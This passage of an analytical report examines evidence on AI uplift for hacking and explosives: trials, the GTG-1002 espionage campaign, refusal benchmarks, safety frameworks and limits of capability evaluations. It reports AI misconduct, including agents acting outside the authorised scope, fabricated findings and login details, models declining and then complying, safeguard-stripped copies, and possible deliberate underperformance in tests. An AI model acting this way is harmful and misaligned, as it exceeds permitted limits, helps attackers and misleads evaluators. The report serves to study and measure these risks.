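Novices benefited most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think it came partly from basic skills and partly from the motivation to continue. A determined criminal may need less encouragement than a volunteer. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not significant either. It also compares only the people who finished. If AI helped weaker novices finish, their slower times would have lowered the AI group's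 average speed, so the true gain could be larger.

The models' safeguards were on during the trial. Half the people with AI were refused at least once, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured roughly what an ordinary user could get, and someone with an unrestricted model might have gained more.

A smaller study, *Script Kiddie Uplift* by Che, Poveda and colleagues, found a clearer effect. It studied "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who rely on code they could not write themselves. In 101 attempts at eight tasks, 38 novices got an average of 0.88 steps further with code written by mid-2025 models than with the internet alone (95 percent interval 0.16 to 1.71). A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, estimated a 59 percent chance that a random person with the code would outperform a random person without it. The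 interval, 46 to 72 percent, includes 50 percent, which would mean no effect. Both estimates favor the group with the code, but getting one step further is much less than completing an attack.

All these novices used models mainly as advisers or sources of code. Some of the RAND researchers also gave the trial's challenges to an agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, running two models publicly available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, June 2026). It solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they stepped in only when a process froze.

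They concluded that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do what most participants with chatbots could not. They did not test this on novices, but so little was left for a person to do that the inference is reasonable for these challenges. It is weaker for real targets, which a novice would first have to choose. One model also benefited from progress another model had already made on the same target, so at least one success was easier than it looked.

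### Uplift to experienced attackers

Llama 3 did not measurably help the experts in Meta's trial, one of whom said the AI "is as bad as I am" at the challenges. The experts completed 6 percent fewer phases with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect two years later. They grouped their 40 participants into 20 pairs with similar experience of penetration testing and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with the agent both scored higher and found more weaknesses. If the agent made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.04 percent of the time. Thirteen of the 20 people with the agent reached the internal network, compared with 3 of the 20 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points. Treating the groups as independent gives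 a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 76 points, and even the low end is a large effect.

All 40 participants broke into the outer part of the network, which suggests that they were more capable than most of RAND's novices. The result is therefore weak evidence about beginners, and it may not apply to the very best attackers either. Someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158, while the best score with the agent was 135. The people without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with the agent found, including one that the experts rated critical.

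The agent may also make attacks more alike. Of the 13 people who used it to reach the internal network, 12 got in through the same entry point. A defender who had closed that entry point could have stopped many of them, at least for a while.

Fifteen of the 20 participants with the agent also took some action against systems outside the authorised area, compared with two of the 20 without AI. This is a serious failure for a professional tester. A criminal has no authorised area to respect, but might still be caught if the agent acted on a monitored system.

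### Uplift to the scale and cost of attacks

A model can increase the number of successful attacks without making any one attack more likely to succeed. If A attackers each make n attempts, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of successes is

A × n × p

Suppose 100 skilled attackers each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 5 percent of the time, for 50 successes. If a model halves the time each attempt takes, they could make 20 attempts each and succeed 100 times. A trial that measured only whether people completed one attack would find no uplift, even though the harm had doubled. Conversely, a model could help a novice complete a challenge in a trial without leading anyone new to commit crimes.

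Trials can measure p and the time or money an attempt takes, but not how many people will decide to attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett et al., 2025) estimates such numbers in nine models of cyber risk, using a panel of human experts and language models that simulate experts. The estimates are informed judgements about how attackers would respond, and no experiment has tested them yet.

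In the study by Yu and colleagues, using the model cost about $7.50 a person, or about 5 percent of the roughly $150 that each participant was paid. The group with the agent produced 173 percent more valid findings in the same eight hours than the group without AI. But experts rejected about 26 percent of its claimed findings, compared with about 19 percent for the group without AI, so someone still had to spend time checking them.

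### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case of AI-assisted hacking is a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic, the group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic said the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, including much of the searching, exploitation and data collection, while people chose the targets and approved a few important steps. It also reported that Claude's output sometimes contained exaggerated findings or made-up login details that did not work.

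Several security researchers doubted how much the case showed. Anthropic had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses and file signatures, that would let other defenders look for the same intruders and check the account. The main figures therefore rest on the company's word. The attackers also relied largely on standard hacking tools, which people have been automating for decades. Critics added that an AI company may benefit from making its product sound powerful. None of this shows that the campaign did not happen, and Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, while outsiders could not.

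Even if the figures are right, the share of work done by AI does not measure uplift. If a model takes over a fraction a of the human work in each attack, the same staff could in principle run

1 / (1 − a)

times as many attacks, or five times as many at 80 percent and ten times at 90 percent. This holds only if people would otherwise have done all that work by hand. If ordinary scripts would have done half of it, the staff would gain much less. Time spent checking invented login details would reduce the gain further.

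The campaign is still good evidence that capable attackers consider agents worth using. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) cite it in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* as a case where failures of refusal policy led to real harm. They argue that judging requests one at a time can miss what a long series of them adds up to. Measuring uplift one step at a time has the same problem, since a model that helps only slightly with each step may help a great deal over a whole campaign.

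### More recorded vulnerabilities, but how many more attacks?

If models were greatly helping attackers, one might expect attackers to exploit many more vulnerabilities. Researchers and companies are certainly recording many more, whether or not attackers have exploited them. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI.

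Exploitation has grown much more slowly. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 vulnerabilities that first showed evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4 percent of the number of vulnerabilities newly recorded in that period, down from 1.9 percent a year earlier, and Clubic reported that the share was still near 1.4 percent in November. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI tools. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* also counted about 200 vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024.

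The steady share offers limited reassurance because the total is growing, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities is growing too. If VulnCheck calculated the November figure in the same way, 1.4 percent of 100,000 would be about 1,400 exploited vulnerabilities, nearly three times the count for the first half of the year. The count of about 200 is therefore better evidence than the share that attackers had not sped up, but it covers only the period to June. Both figures also omit undetected attacks.

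Other measures suggest attackers are getting faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Rapid7, another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. Rapid7's count covers only serious vulnerabilities, so it can double while VulnCheck's broader count barely changes.

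Published exploit code is a less reliable sign of how much models help attackers. VulnCheck tracked more than 14,400 exploits in 2025, 16.5 percent more than in 2024. AI-written code accounted for much of the increase, but much of that code did not work, CIO Dive reported.

None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. Attackers choose among available vulnerabilities and may already have had as many as they could use. Many intrusions also begin with a stolen password or a deceived employee, and a model that helped attackers steal passwords or deceive employees would not affect the counts.

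### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

The same gap between test results and real damage lay behind the argument over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted the model in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, and sceptics pointed out that the launch of the similarly rated GPT-5.5 had not caused a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whom critics had accused of alarmism, described himself as "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

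In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence and reached different conclusions about writing exploits and finding vulnerabilities. For exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), so the intervals overlap. Part of the dispute over how the two models compare arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5.

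Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery less clear. Compared with their 2025 average, 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious vulnerabilities in April and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, its programme for defenders. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier AI tools.

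Curl is a hard test because other tools had already searched it, so a model that finds few flaws there may still find more elsewhere. Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although it found no new kinds of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That would save time for people checking its reports.

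The absence of a catastrophe in the model's first two months is weak evidence in this dispute. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, and defenders were using it to fix vulnerabilities, so even a very dangerous model might have caused little damage in that time.

### Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

Project Glasswing provides some of the best evidence for the defenders' side. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the excluded firms, those with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and fixed them as quickly as before. The number that attackers exploited did not change, but the share exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch.

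Mosk interprets this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did. The fall in the share is weaker evidence for that than it appears, because the share would fall by more than half if disclosures more than doubled and attackers carried on as before. The number did not change, so the extra disclosures did not obviously help attackers, but it would also have stayed the same if defenders had mostly fixed flaws that nobody was going to use. The firms with access were not chosen at random. They received free use of the model as well as permission to use it, so Mosk's estimate combines the effects of both.

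*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, gives reasons why attackers may gain more from AI than defenders. The most capable AI is expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they need to protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Future systems might also carry out whole attacks faster than people can respond.

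Defenders don't have to find everything to benefit, though. Suppose that a program has ten usable flaws and an attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding each one. The chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If the defender searches first and independently removes each flaw with 80 percent probability, at least one flaw will remain about 89 percent of the time. But the attacker's chance of finding one falls to

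1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

The defender's search has cut the risk by almost three-quarters, but it usually leaves the program unsafe. The benefit depends on the defender searching first, with a model at least comparable to the attacker's, and on which flaws each side finds. If both use similar models, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever starts earlier.

A vendor's fix also protects only the people who install it. Sperisen and colleagues expect that unskilled people will soon be able to exploit many unpatched systems, if they cannot already. They add that tests of attack alone don't measure what AI does for defenders. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that, so far, frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. His judgement is about software makers, and a hospital or small business benefits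 from their stronger software only when it updates its machines.

The gains may also spread beyond the firms that have the best models. Mosk found that after the launch, independent researchers who had previously searched only the Glasswing firms' code reported 57 percent fewer vulnerabilities in it, but about two and a half times as many in other companies' software, which Anthropic's programme had not reached.

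## What has been measured about explosives instructions?

Researchers know far more about how often AI models answer questions about explosives than about whether the answers are correct. Almost nothing public shows whether a correct answer would bring a person closer to building a device. In a hacking trial, researchers can watch whether a novice's attack on a purpose-built server works, but they cannot run an equivalent trial with a bomb. The evidence therefore consists mostly of refusal rates, with a few judgements of accuracy and police statements about real cases.

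### Answering, being right and being useful

For a model to help someone build a device, it has to answer, the answer has to be correct, and the person must not already have equally good information to hand. The probability that a request leads to real help is

P(help) = P(answers) × P(correct | answers) × P(adds to the baseline | correct)

Suppose one model answers 20 percent of requests about explosives and is right 90 percent of the time when it does. Another answers 60 percent but is right only 20 percent of the time. If half of the correct answers add something to the baseline, the first model helps with 9 percent of requests and the second with 6 percent. Ranking the models by how often they refuse would make the second look more dangerous. The second model is still unsafe because it gives wrong answers to 48 percent of requests, against 2 percent for the first, and a wrong answer about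 explosives can kill the person who follows it or people nearby.

Most public tests report only the first factor. To check the second fully, someone would have to follow the instructions, which takes a licensed site, trained staff and legal permission. Researchers can instead ask explosives specialists to read the answers, which is much safer. But specialists tend to fill gaps from experience, so instructions that look complete to them may leave a beginner stuck. Even keeping the answers can raise legal problems. In the United Kingdom, it is an offence to possess documents likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. Researchers may well have one, but they need to be sure before they begin.

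Measuring the third factor requires a trial with people, and researchers could safely ask them only to write plans. As the biology studies showed, better plans do not necessarily lead to better practical work. Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial of any explosives task. Government laboratories have the sites and authority to do some of this work, but they also have good reasons to keep the results secret.

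### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

Of the public tests, a 2026 pilot by Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, comes closest to covering all three factors. The press release announcing the results, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), calls it the first AI benchmark built specifically for terrorist and violent-extremist misuse.

The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. They asked each question once and did not follow up or try again after a refusal. The questions covered 26 of the roughly 150 kinds of terrorist misuse the organisation had listed. The testers wrote three versions of each request, one with a harmful purpose, one with a harmless purpose and one with no purpose given.

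Models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, about a third of those about knives, firearms and improvised chemical weapons, and 57 percent of requests overall. Developers seem to have trained their models most heavily to refuse the best-known kind of dangerous question. The testers judged that about a third of all responses gave usable help beyond an ordinary web search.

The explosives figure probably comes from a small sample. If the testers spread the responses evenly over the 26 kinds of misuse, and explosives were one of them, about 95 responses concerned explosives. A rate of 80 percent from 95 responses has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and more because several responses came from each model. Each model would also have answered only three or four explosives questions, far too few to rank the models on this subject.

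Refusals are also hard to count. In 15 percent of all responses, the model began by declining and then supplied the content anyway. The testers counted these separately and found a refusal rate of 57 percent. If they had only searched for the language of refusal, the rate would have been 72 percent. Models complied with 17 percent of requests when the stated purpose was harmful and 42 percent when it was harmless, although the technical content was the same. The overall refusal rate therefore depends partly on how many requests of each kind the testers included.

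Tech Against Terrorism itself warned that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because the seriousness of the help matters more than how often a model declines. The testers needed a baseline to judge how serious the help was.

### How the pilot judged usefulness and accuracy

For each request, the testers had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in public sources in a comparable time. They then graded how far the model's answer went beyond this baseline. On questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a group that seems to have included explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that exceeded the baseline. Nine gave content that the testers judged technically accurate and usable, including instructions for making explosives. The counts combine several kinds of weapon, so they do not show how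 many models gave such an answer about explosives.

Most tests of refusals have no baseline, and one of this kind is better than none. But it measures uplift over an automated search, so the result depends on how good that search was. An agent that searched briefly, or tended to avoid collecting dangerous material, would have set the baseline too low and made the models look more useful than they were. A person planning an attack may have weeks to look, so an answer that beats a quick search might add nothing to what a long one would find. The grades could also understate uplift, because a real novice may search less well than the competent person the testers had in mind.

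The judgements of accuracy are harder to assess. When it announced the results, Tech Against Terrorism did not name the graders, describe any physical check, or report how often two graders agreed. The choice of grader matters because an automated one may give credit for confident technical language that an explosives specialist would recognise as wrong.

Even a small rate of error could matter, because the testers counted a model if it produced a single qualifying answer. Suppose that each model gave ten answers about weapons of this kind, that none of them really exceeded the baseline, and that the graders wrongly credited 5 percent. The chance that a given model would receive at least one mistaken credit is

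1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

so about 11 of the 27 models would appear in the count by mistake. The ten answers and the 5 percent are invented, and the real graders may have done much better. But a count of models with at least one bad answer will always grow as testers ask more questions, and it cannot show how often a user would get such an answer.

Tech Against Terrorism describes the pilot as a deliberately conservative floor because it used only single questions in English. That is fair for the models' willingness to answer, since a persistent user could probably get more out of them. But the estimate of useful help could be too high if the baseline was too low or the graders were too generous.

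### Which models were in the test

The 27 models were not representative of the models people use. Twenty-three were open-weight and only four were closed. They ranged in size from 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the largest available. Each model counted about equally towards the averages, however many users it had.

Two of the 27 models were altered copies from which other people had removed the safeguards. They complied with 89 and 100 percent of all requests. If they complied with explosives requests at the same rates, and each model received the same number of questions, these two produced about 35 percent of the explosives responses that were not refusals, and the other 25 models refused about 86 percent of explosives requests, compared with 80 percent for all 27. The altered copies belong in a study of the worst case, but they lower an average refusal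 rate that readers may take to describe ordinary chatbots.

Small models may answer readily but know little chemistry, which raises the measured willingness of the whole group without adding much danger. Reporting each model's willingness and accuracy separately would therefore be more informative than averaging either over the group. The ranking by model is still useful because it shows that being open or closed did not decide how well a model did. Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from a research institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest.

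### SoSBench and other tests of willingness

An earlier benchmark, *SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), asked many more questions about explosives. It tested 26 models with 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six scientific fields, and the chemistry requests centred on explosives. The researchers considered existing tests either too simple, because they asked for dangerous help in everyday words, or too harmless, because they relied on multiple-choice questions that a model has no reason to refuse. They took hazards from published regulations and safety standards and had a language model write varied requests that required scientific knowledge to understand.

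The score was the share of responses that violated the usual policies on harmful content. It was 84.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.3 percent for GPT-4.1. These figures average all six fields, so explosives account for about a sixth of each. Both models have long since been replaced. Larger models and models that reasoned for longer gave fewer harmful responses, but the improvement levelled off.

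The way the researchers selected the requests probably raised the rates. They tried each candidate on three small models with weak safeguards, had an automated classifier judge the replies, and aimed to drop any request that produced no harmful reply. This avoids wasting questions, but it also makes the benchmark overrepresent requests that models are likely to answer. A rate of 50 percent on these requests does not mean the model would answer half of all dangerous chemistry questions people ask.

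Jiang and colleagues also made a short version with 300 requests, and models' scores on it almost perfectly matched their scores on the full set (a correlation of 0.997). This is good evidence that the comparison between models depends little on which questions happened to be chosen, but it doesn't show whether the chemistry was right. A confidently stated but invented procedure could receive the same score as a working one. That may be acceptable for the researchers' purpose, which was to measure whether models obey safety rules.

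The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots, and its results call for similar caution. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported in March 2026 that eight of the ten had helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. The worst helped every time, while Claude actively discouraged the user in 76 percent of responses. The requests were about planning violent attacks in general, and the percentages again measure willingness to help. Models in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, by contrast, refused four out of five explosives requests, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on what the testers ask.

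### The exercise by Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic's testers had simulated users make plainly harmful requests, and gave the models standing instructions that encouraged compliance. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more permissive than the testers had expected and helped with some of the requests, including some about explosives. The testers usually didn't need elaborate tricks to get this help.

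This was a worrying result for two models in public use at the time, but the test conditions made the models more likely to cooperate. OpenAI (2025) explained that both companies had relaxed some of the safeguards that operate outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests. An ordinary user would have faced those safeguards as well as the model's own training. OpenAI also said that the tests were meant to explore what models might attempt, not to estimate how likely this was in practice, and that the results were not directly representative of real-world misbehaviour.

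VentureBeat reported that both companies found models that reason before answering more resistant to misuse than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. By the time the results came out on 27 August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it described as substantially more resistant to misuse, and several generations have followed. The exercise therefore shows what safety training failed to prevent in 2025 but is weak evidence about current models. It also does not establish how useful the help was. The answers were detailed, but language models can easily produce detail, so it is not evidence of accuracy.

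### Is the information already public?

A common objection to all these tests is that a model that explains how to make explosives only repeats what anyone can find with a search engine. Such instructions have circulated in print and online for decades. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, makes this point in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026). He expects more attacks to involve AI in some way, but he doubts that AI will make attacks much more frequent or more successful, since success depends on much more than information.

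Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, conceded to DW that a determined person will eventually find most of the information, but argued that models make the search faster, easier and more complete, so people who once lacked the time or ability can get further. He is more worried by the conversation itself, in which a model would be "a bomb-making coach" rather than a manual.

The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of help. The objection is strongest when a model only supplies facts, and the reply depends on what else the model can do.

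A model might help a beginner by reliably picking out sound instructions, even if all of them are already public. Someone who finds ten sets online may not know which are sound, and some are useless or likely to injure the reader. But this benefit depends entirely on the model's accuracy, which is the factor researchers have measured least. A model that confidently picked a bad set could leave the beginner worse off than a long search would have.

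Correction is harder to replace with a search engine, because a web page cannot answer questions about why an attempt went wrong. Models already give this kind of help well in virology, according to the study of laboratory troubleshooting described earlier. Nobody has published a comparable result for explosives, and a test made of single questions cannot produce one because correction takes several exchanges.

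A model might also encourage someone to commit violence. Emily Klein of Moonshot, an organisation that works against online extremism, told DW that there wasn't necessarily evidence of AI causing more people to become terrorists, but suggested that it could shorten the path to violence for people already on it by agreeing with their grievances. The Christchurch Call Foundation and a partner are trying to measure something close to this. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes their plan for a benchmark of how chatbots behave in whole conversations.

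The existing tests mostly examine the information that models supply, where the objection is strongest. They leave out the help that the reply relies on, which is correcting and encouraging bomb-makers. Sceptics can fairly say that no one has shown this help to have much effect, but almost no one has studied it, as critics of the companies can fairly answer.

Some researchers also doubt that violent groups will make much use of what models can do. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the habit in terrorism research of treating extremists as quick and skilled adopters of new technology. Their criticism is a useful warning against reading a capability score as a forecast. It applies better to organisations than to a lone attacker, who may only need to open an app he already uses for other things.

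### What the documented cases show

On 1 January 2025, a vehicle exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The driver, a serving US Army soldier, shot himself just before the explosion, which left seven other people with minor injuries. Six days later, the Las Vegas police said that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, including to ask about explosives. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

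OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already publicly available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. This is compatible with the sheriff's account of what the man had used, but neither statement established what he would have done without the model.

The known facts about the man suggest that the uplift was small. He was a soldier with special forces experience, so his baseline was much higher than a novice's. An official from the US agency that regulates explosives said that the device was less sophisticated than one would expect from someone with that background. However, OpenAI's statement addressed only whether the facts were public, not whether a chatbot had saved him time or helped him choose among sources, and the company had an obvious interest in playing down its product's role. The police had less reason to play it down, but they published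 no analysis of whether the chatbot's answers changed the device.

In a second case, in May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the explosion. US prosecutors alleged that he had earlier used an AI chat program to research explosives, and that an accomplice had sent him materials and experimented with him at his home. If that is right, he had a human partner for the work a chatbot could not do, and it is hard to separate the program's effect from the partner's.

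Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as what it calls an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. It links these cases to at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Many such cases don't involve explosives. For example, DW describes a stabbing at a Finnish school by an attacker who had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. A link between a chatbot and a death also doesn't mean the chatbot contributed to it. As more people use chatbots for everyday questions, more attackers will have used them too, even if chatbots don't make attackers more capable.

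The cases do show that people planning explosions have put questions to chatbots, so the threat model behind these tests has a basis in real events. They also show why warnings are a weak safeguard. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT gave warnings in the Las Vegas case, and the man went ahead.

Investigators could learn more from the same cases by comparing a suspect's chat logs with the device. If he made an error, asked the model about it and then changed the design, that would be fairly direct evidence of uplift. If the model only repeated a page he had already visited, the search-engine objection would look right for that case. DW notes that security agencies often don't release such details. For explosives, they have good reason not to publish them in full, but they could still say whether a model's advice changed what the suspect did.

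### Explosives in the developers' frameworks

There are few capability results for explosives partly because of developers' safety frameworks. Developers regularly test for the dangers that have a capability threshold in these frameworks, but the published frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no threshold for conventional explosives.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Its CBRN tiers concern biological and chemical threats, with priority given to biological ones, and none mentions conventional explosives. An ordinary bomb is not a chemical weapon in the usual legal sense, because a chemical weapon harms people through toxicity. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity,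 and AI self-improvement. OpenAI began rewriting it in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the list may change.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets misuse thresholds for Google DeepMind's models in CBRN, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Google says it continues to look for other areas of severe risk. Anthropic's summary of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) mentions a threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons and an earlier one for CBRN weapons, but does not mention explosives.

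All three companies prohibit this use of their models. In 2025, Anthropic added high-yield explosives to the weapons named in its usage policy. OpenAI's usage policies of that year ruled out help with both conventional and CBRN weapons, and Google's guidelines for its Gemini app exclude guides to building weapons. A prohibition gives a developer reason to train refusals and check that they work, but it does not commit the developer to measuring how much a model without safeguards could help a bomb-maker, or to taking any particular action when that ability grows. Tests of general chemistry may reveal some of that ability, but the companies have not said what level of it would worry them.

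The scale of harm alone cannot justify leaving explosives out of the frameworks. OpenAI counts as severe any incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and the 1995 bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. There are still arguments for the omission, since the frameworks are for the most extreme harms and a conventional bomb usually kills fewer people than a successful biological attack could.

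Novelty may better explain why OpenAI omits explosives from the capabilities it tracks. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Bombs made from public instructions are an old danger, so they could fail the novelty criterion however deadly they are. This is an inference, since OpenAI does not give its reasons for the omission. If it is correct, OpenAI's choice of what to measure already accounts for the objection that people can find such instructions with a search engine.

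OpenAI's tiers for other weapons show what a threshold for explosives might look like. The lowest CBRN tier covers models that give minimal advantage over search engines or public information, or minor help to experts. Its examples include step-by-step guidance and help with common failures, so OpenAI does not treat coaching alone as a sign of greater danger. A model reaches the next tier if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date keeps the baseline from rising as new chatbots appear. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot used present-day web searches as its baseline, so the same answer could count as uplift under one method but not the other.

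A threshold based on deaths in a single incident would still miss much of the harm from explosives. Ten attacks that each killed ten people would cause 100 deaths, but none would reach OpenAI's figure of 50. Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test terrorist misuse as a separate category before releasing a model, partly because reviews aimed at cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks miss most of what terrorists do. A developer could do this without adding explosives to its list of catastrophic risks. The developer would need specialists to judge a sample of answers for accuracy, a stated baseline, and separate figures for how often the model answered and how good the answers were.

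## What does it prove when a model fails a test or refuses a request?

A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can do so under those conditions. A model that fails to break in may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, had poor tools, declined to try or underperformed on purpose. A refusal is even weaker evidence of inability, because a model can refuse to do something it does well. These limits matter because a developer who wants to call a model safe usually has to show that it cannot do something dangerous.

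### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model can take over a certain kind of network. A model without the ability will always fail the test. A model with the ability will fail with some probability f, which depends on how well the evaluators draw out its performance. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

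f / (1 + f)

If the elicitation is thorough and a capable model would fail the test only 5 percent of the time, a failure cuts the chance that the model is capable from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If the elicitation is poor and a capable model would fail 60 percent of the time, that chance is still about 38 percent after a failure. In practice nobody knows how often a capable model would fail, because estimating this would require knowing how well the model could do at its best.

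Successes can mislead too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an ExploitBench task in which Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to take control. The attack was real, but it relied partly on memory, which the test was not meant to measure. Evaluators could discover this because a successful run leaves a record of how the model did it, whereas a failed run records only what the model happened to try.

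### Token budgets and time limits

The best evidence that failures depend on the test comes from changing the token budget. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance in AISI's simulated networks by up to 59 percent.

Progress rose with the logarithm of the token budget and did not plateau. On The Last Ones, ten times as many tokens gave Claude Opus 4.6 about six more steps, so each further step raised the total number of tokens by about 47 percent. If the pattern continued, the model would need roughly 50 billion tokens to average all 32 steps, about 500 times the largest budget AISI tried. At AISI's figure of about $85 per 100 million tokens, that would cost more than $40,000. The pattern could easily break down long before then, since some obstacles may require knowledge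 or judgement that more tokens cannot supply, but a failure at 100 million tokens does not show where the limit is.

AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks also lowers scores, as does the simple software that connects the models to their tools. Recent models benefit most from a higher limit, so the current one probably also makes progress look slower than it is.

Lyptus Research measured the effect of the budget on time horizons, using 291 hacking tasks. With two million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours, The Decoder reports. With ten million tokens, the figure was 10.5 hours. At Lyptus's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, the larger budget was worth

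5.7 × log₂(10.5 / 3.1) ≈ 10 months

of progress. The model itself had not changed.

Part of that gain may have come from giving the model a second attempt. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the results, Lyptus used the larger budget to rerun only the tasks that the model had failed. A model that solves a task half the time has a 75 percent chance of solving it at least once in two attempts, even on the same budget. Rerunning every task would have separated the effect of the larger budget from that of the second attempt. The distinction matters less for judging risk, because an attacker can also try again.

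Time limits have a similar effect. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra attacked a widely used, hardened browser with the help of up to 64 subordinate agents. It produced a working attack after 29 hours, but against a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If the testers had stopped after a day, they would have recorded a failure. Astra failed all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges on real products, so the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 41 percent. The two results do not conflict, because the targets were different. The browser test shows why OpenAI calls its evaluations "a lower bound" on what the model can do.

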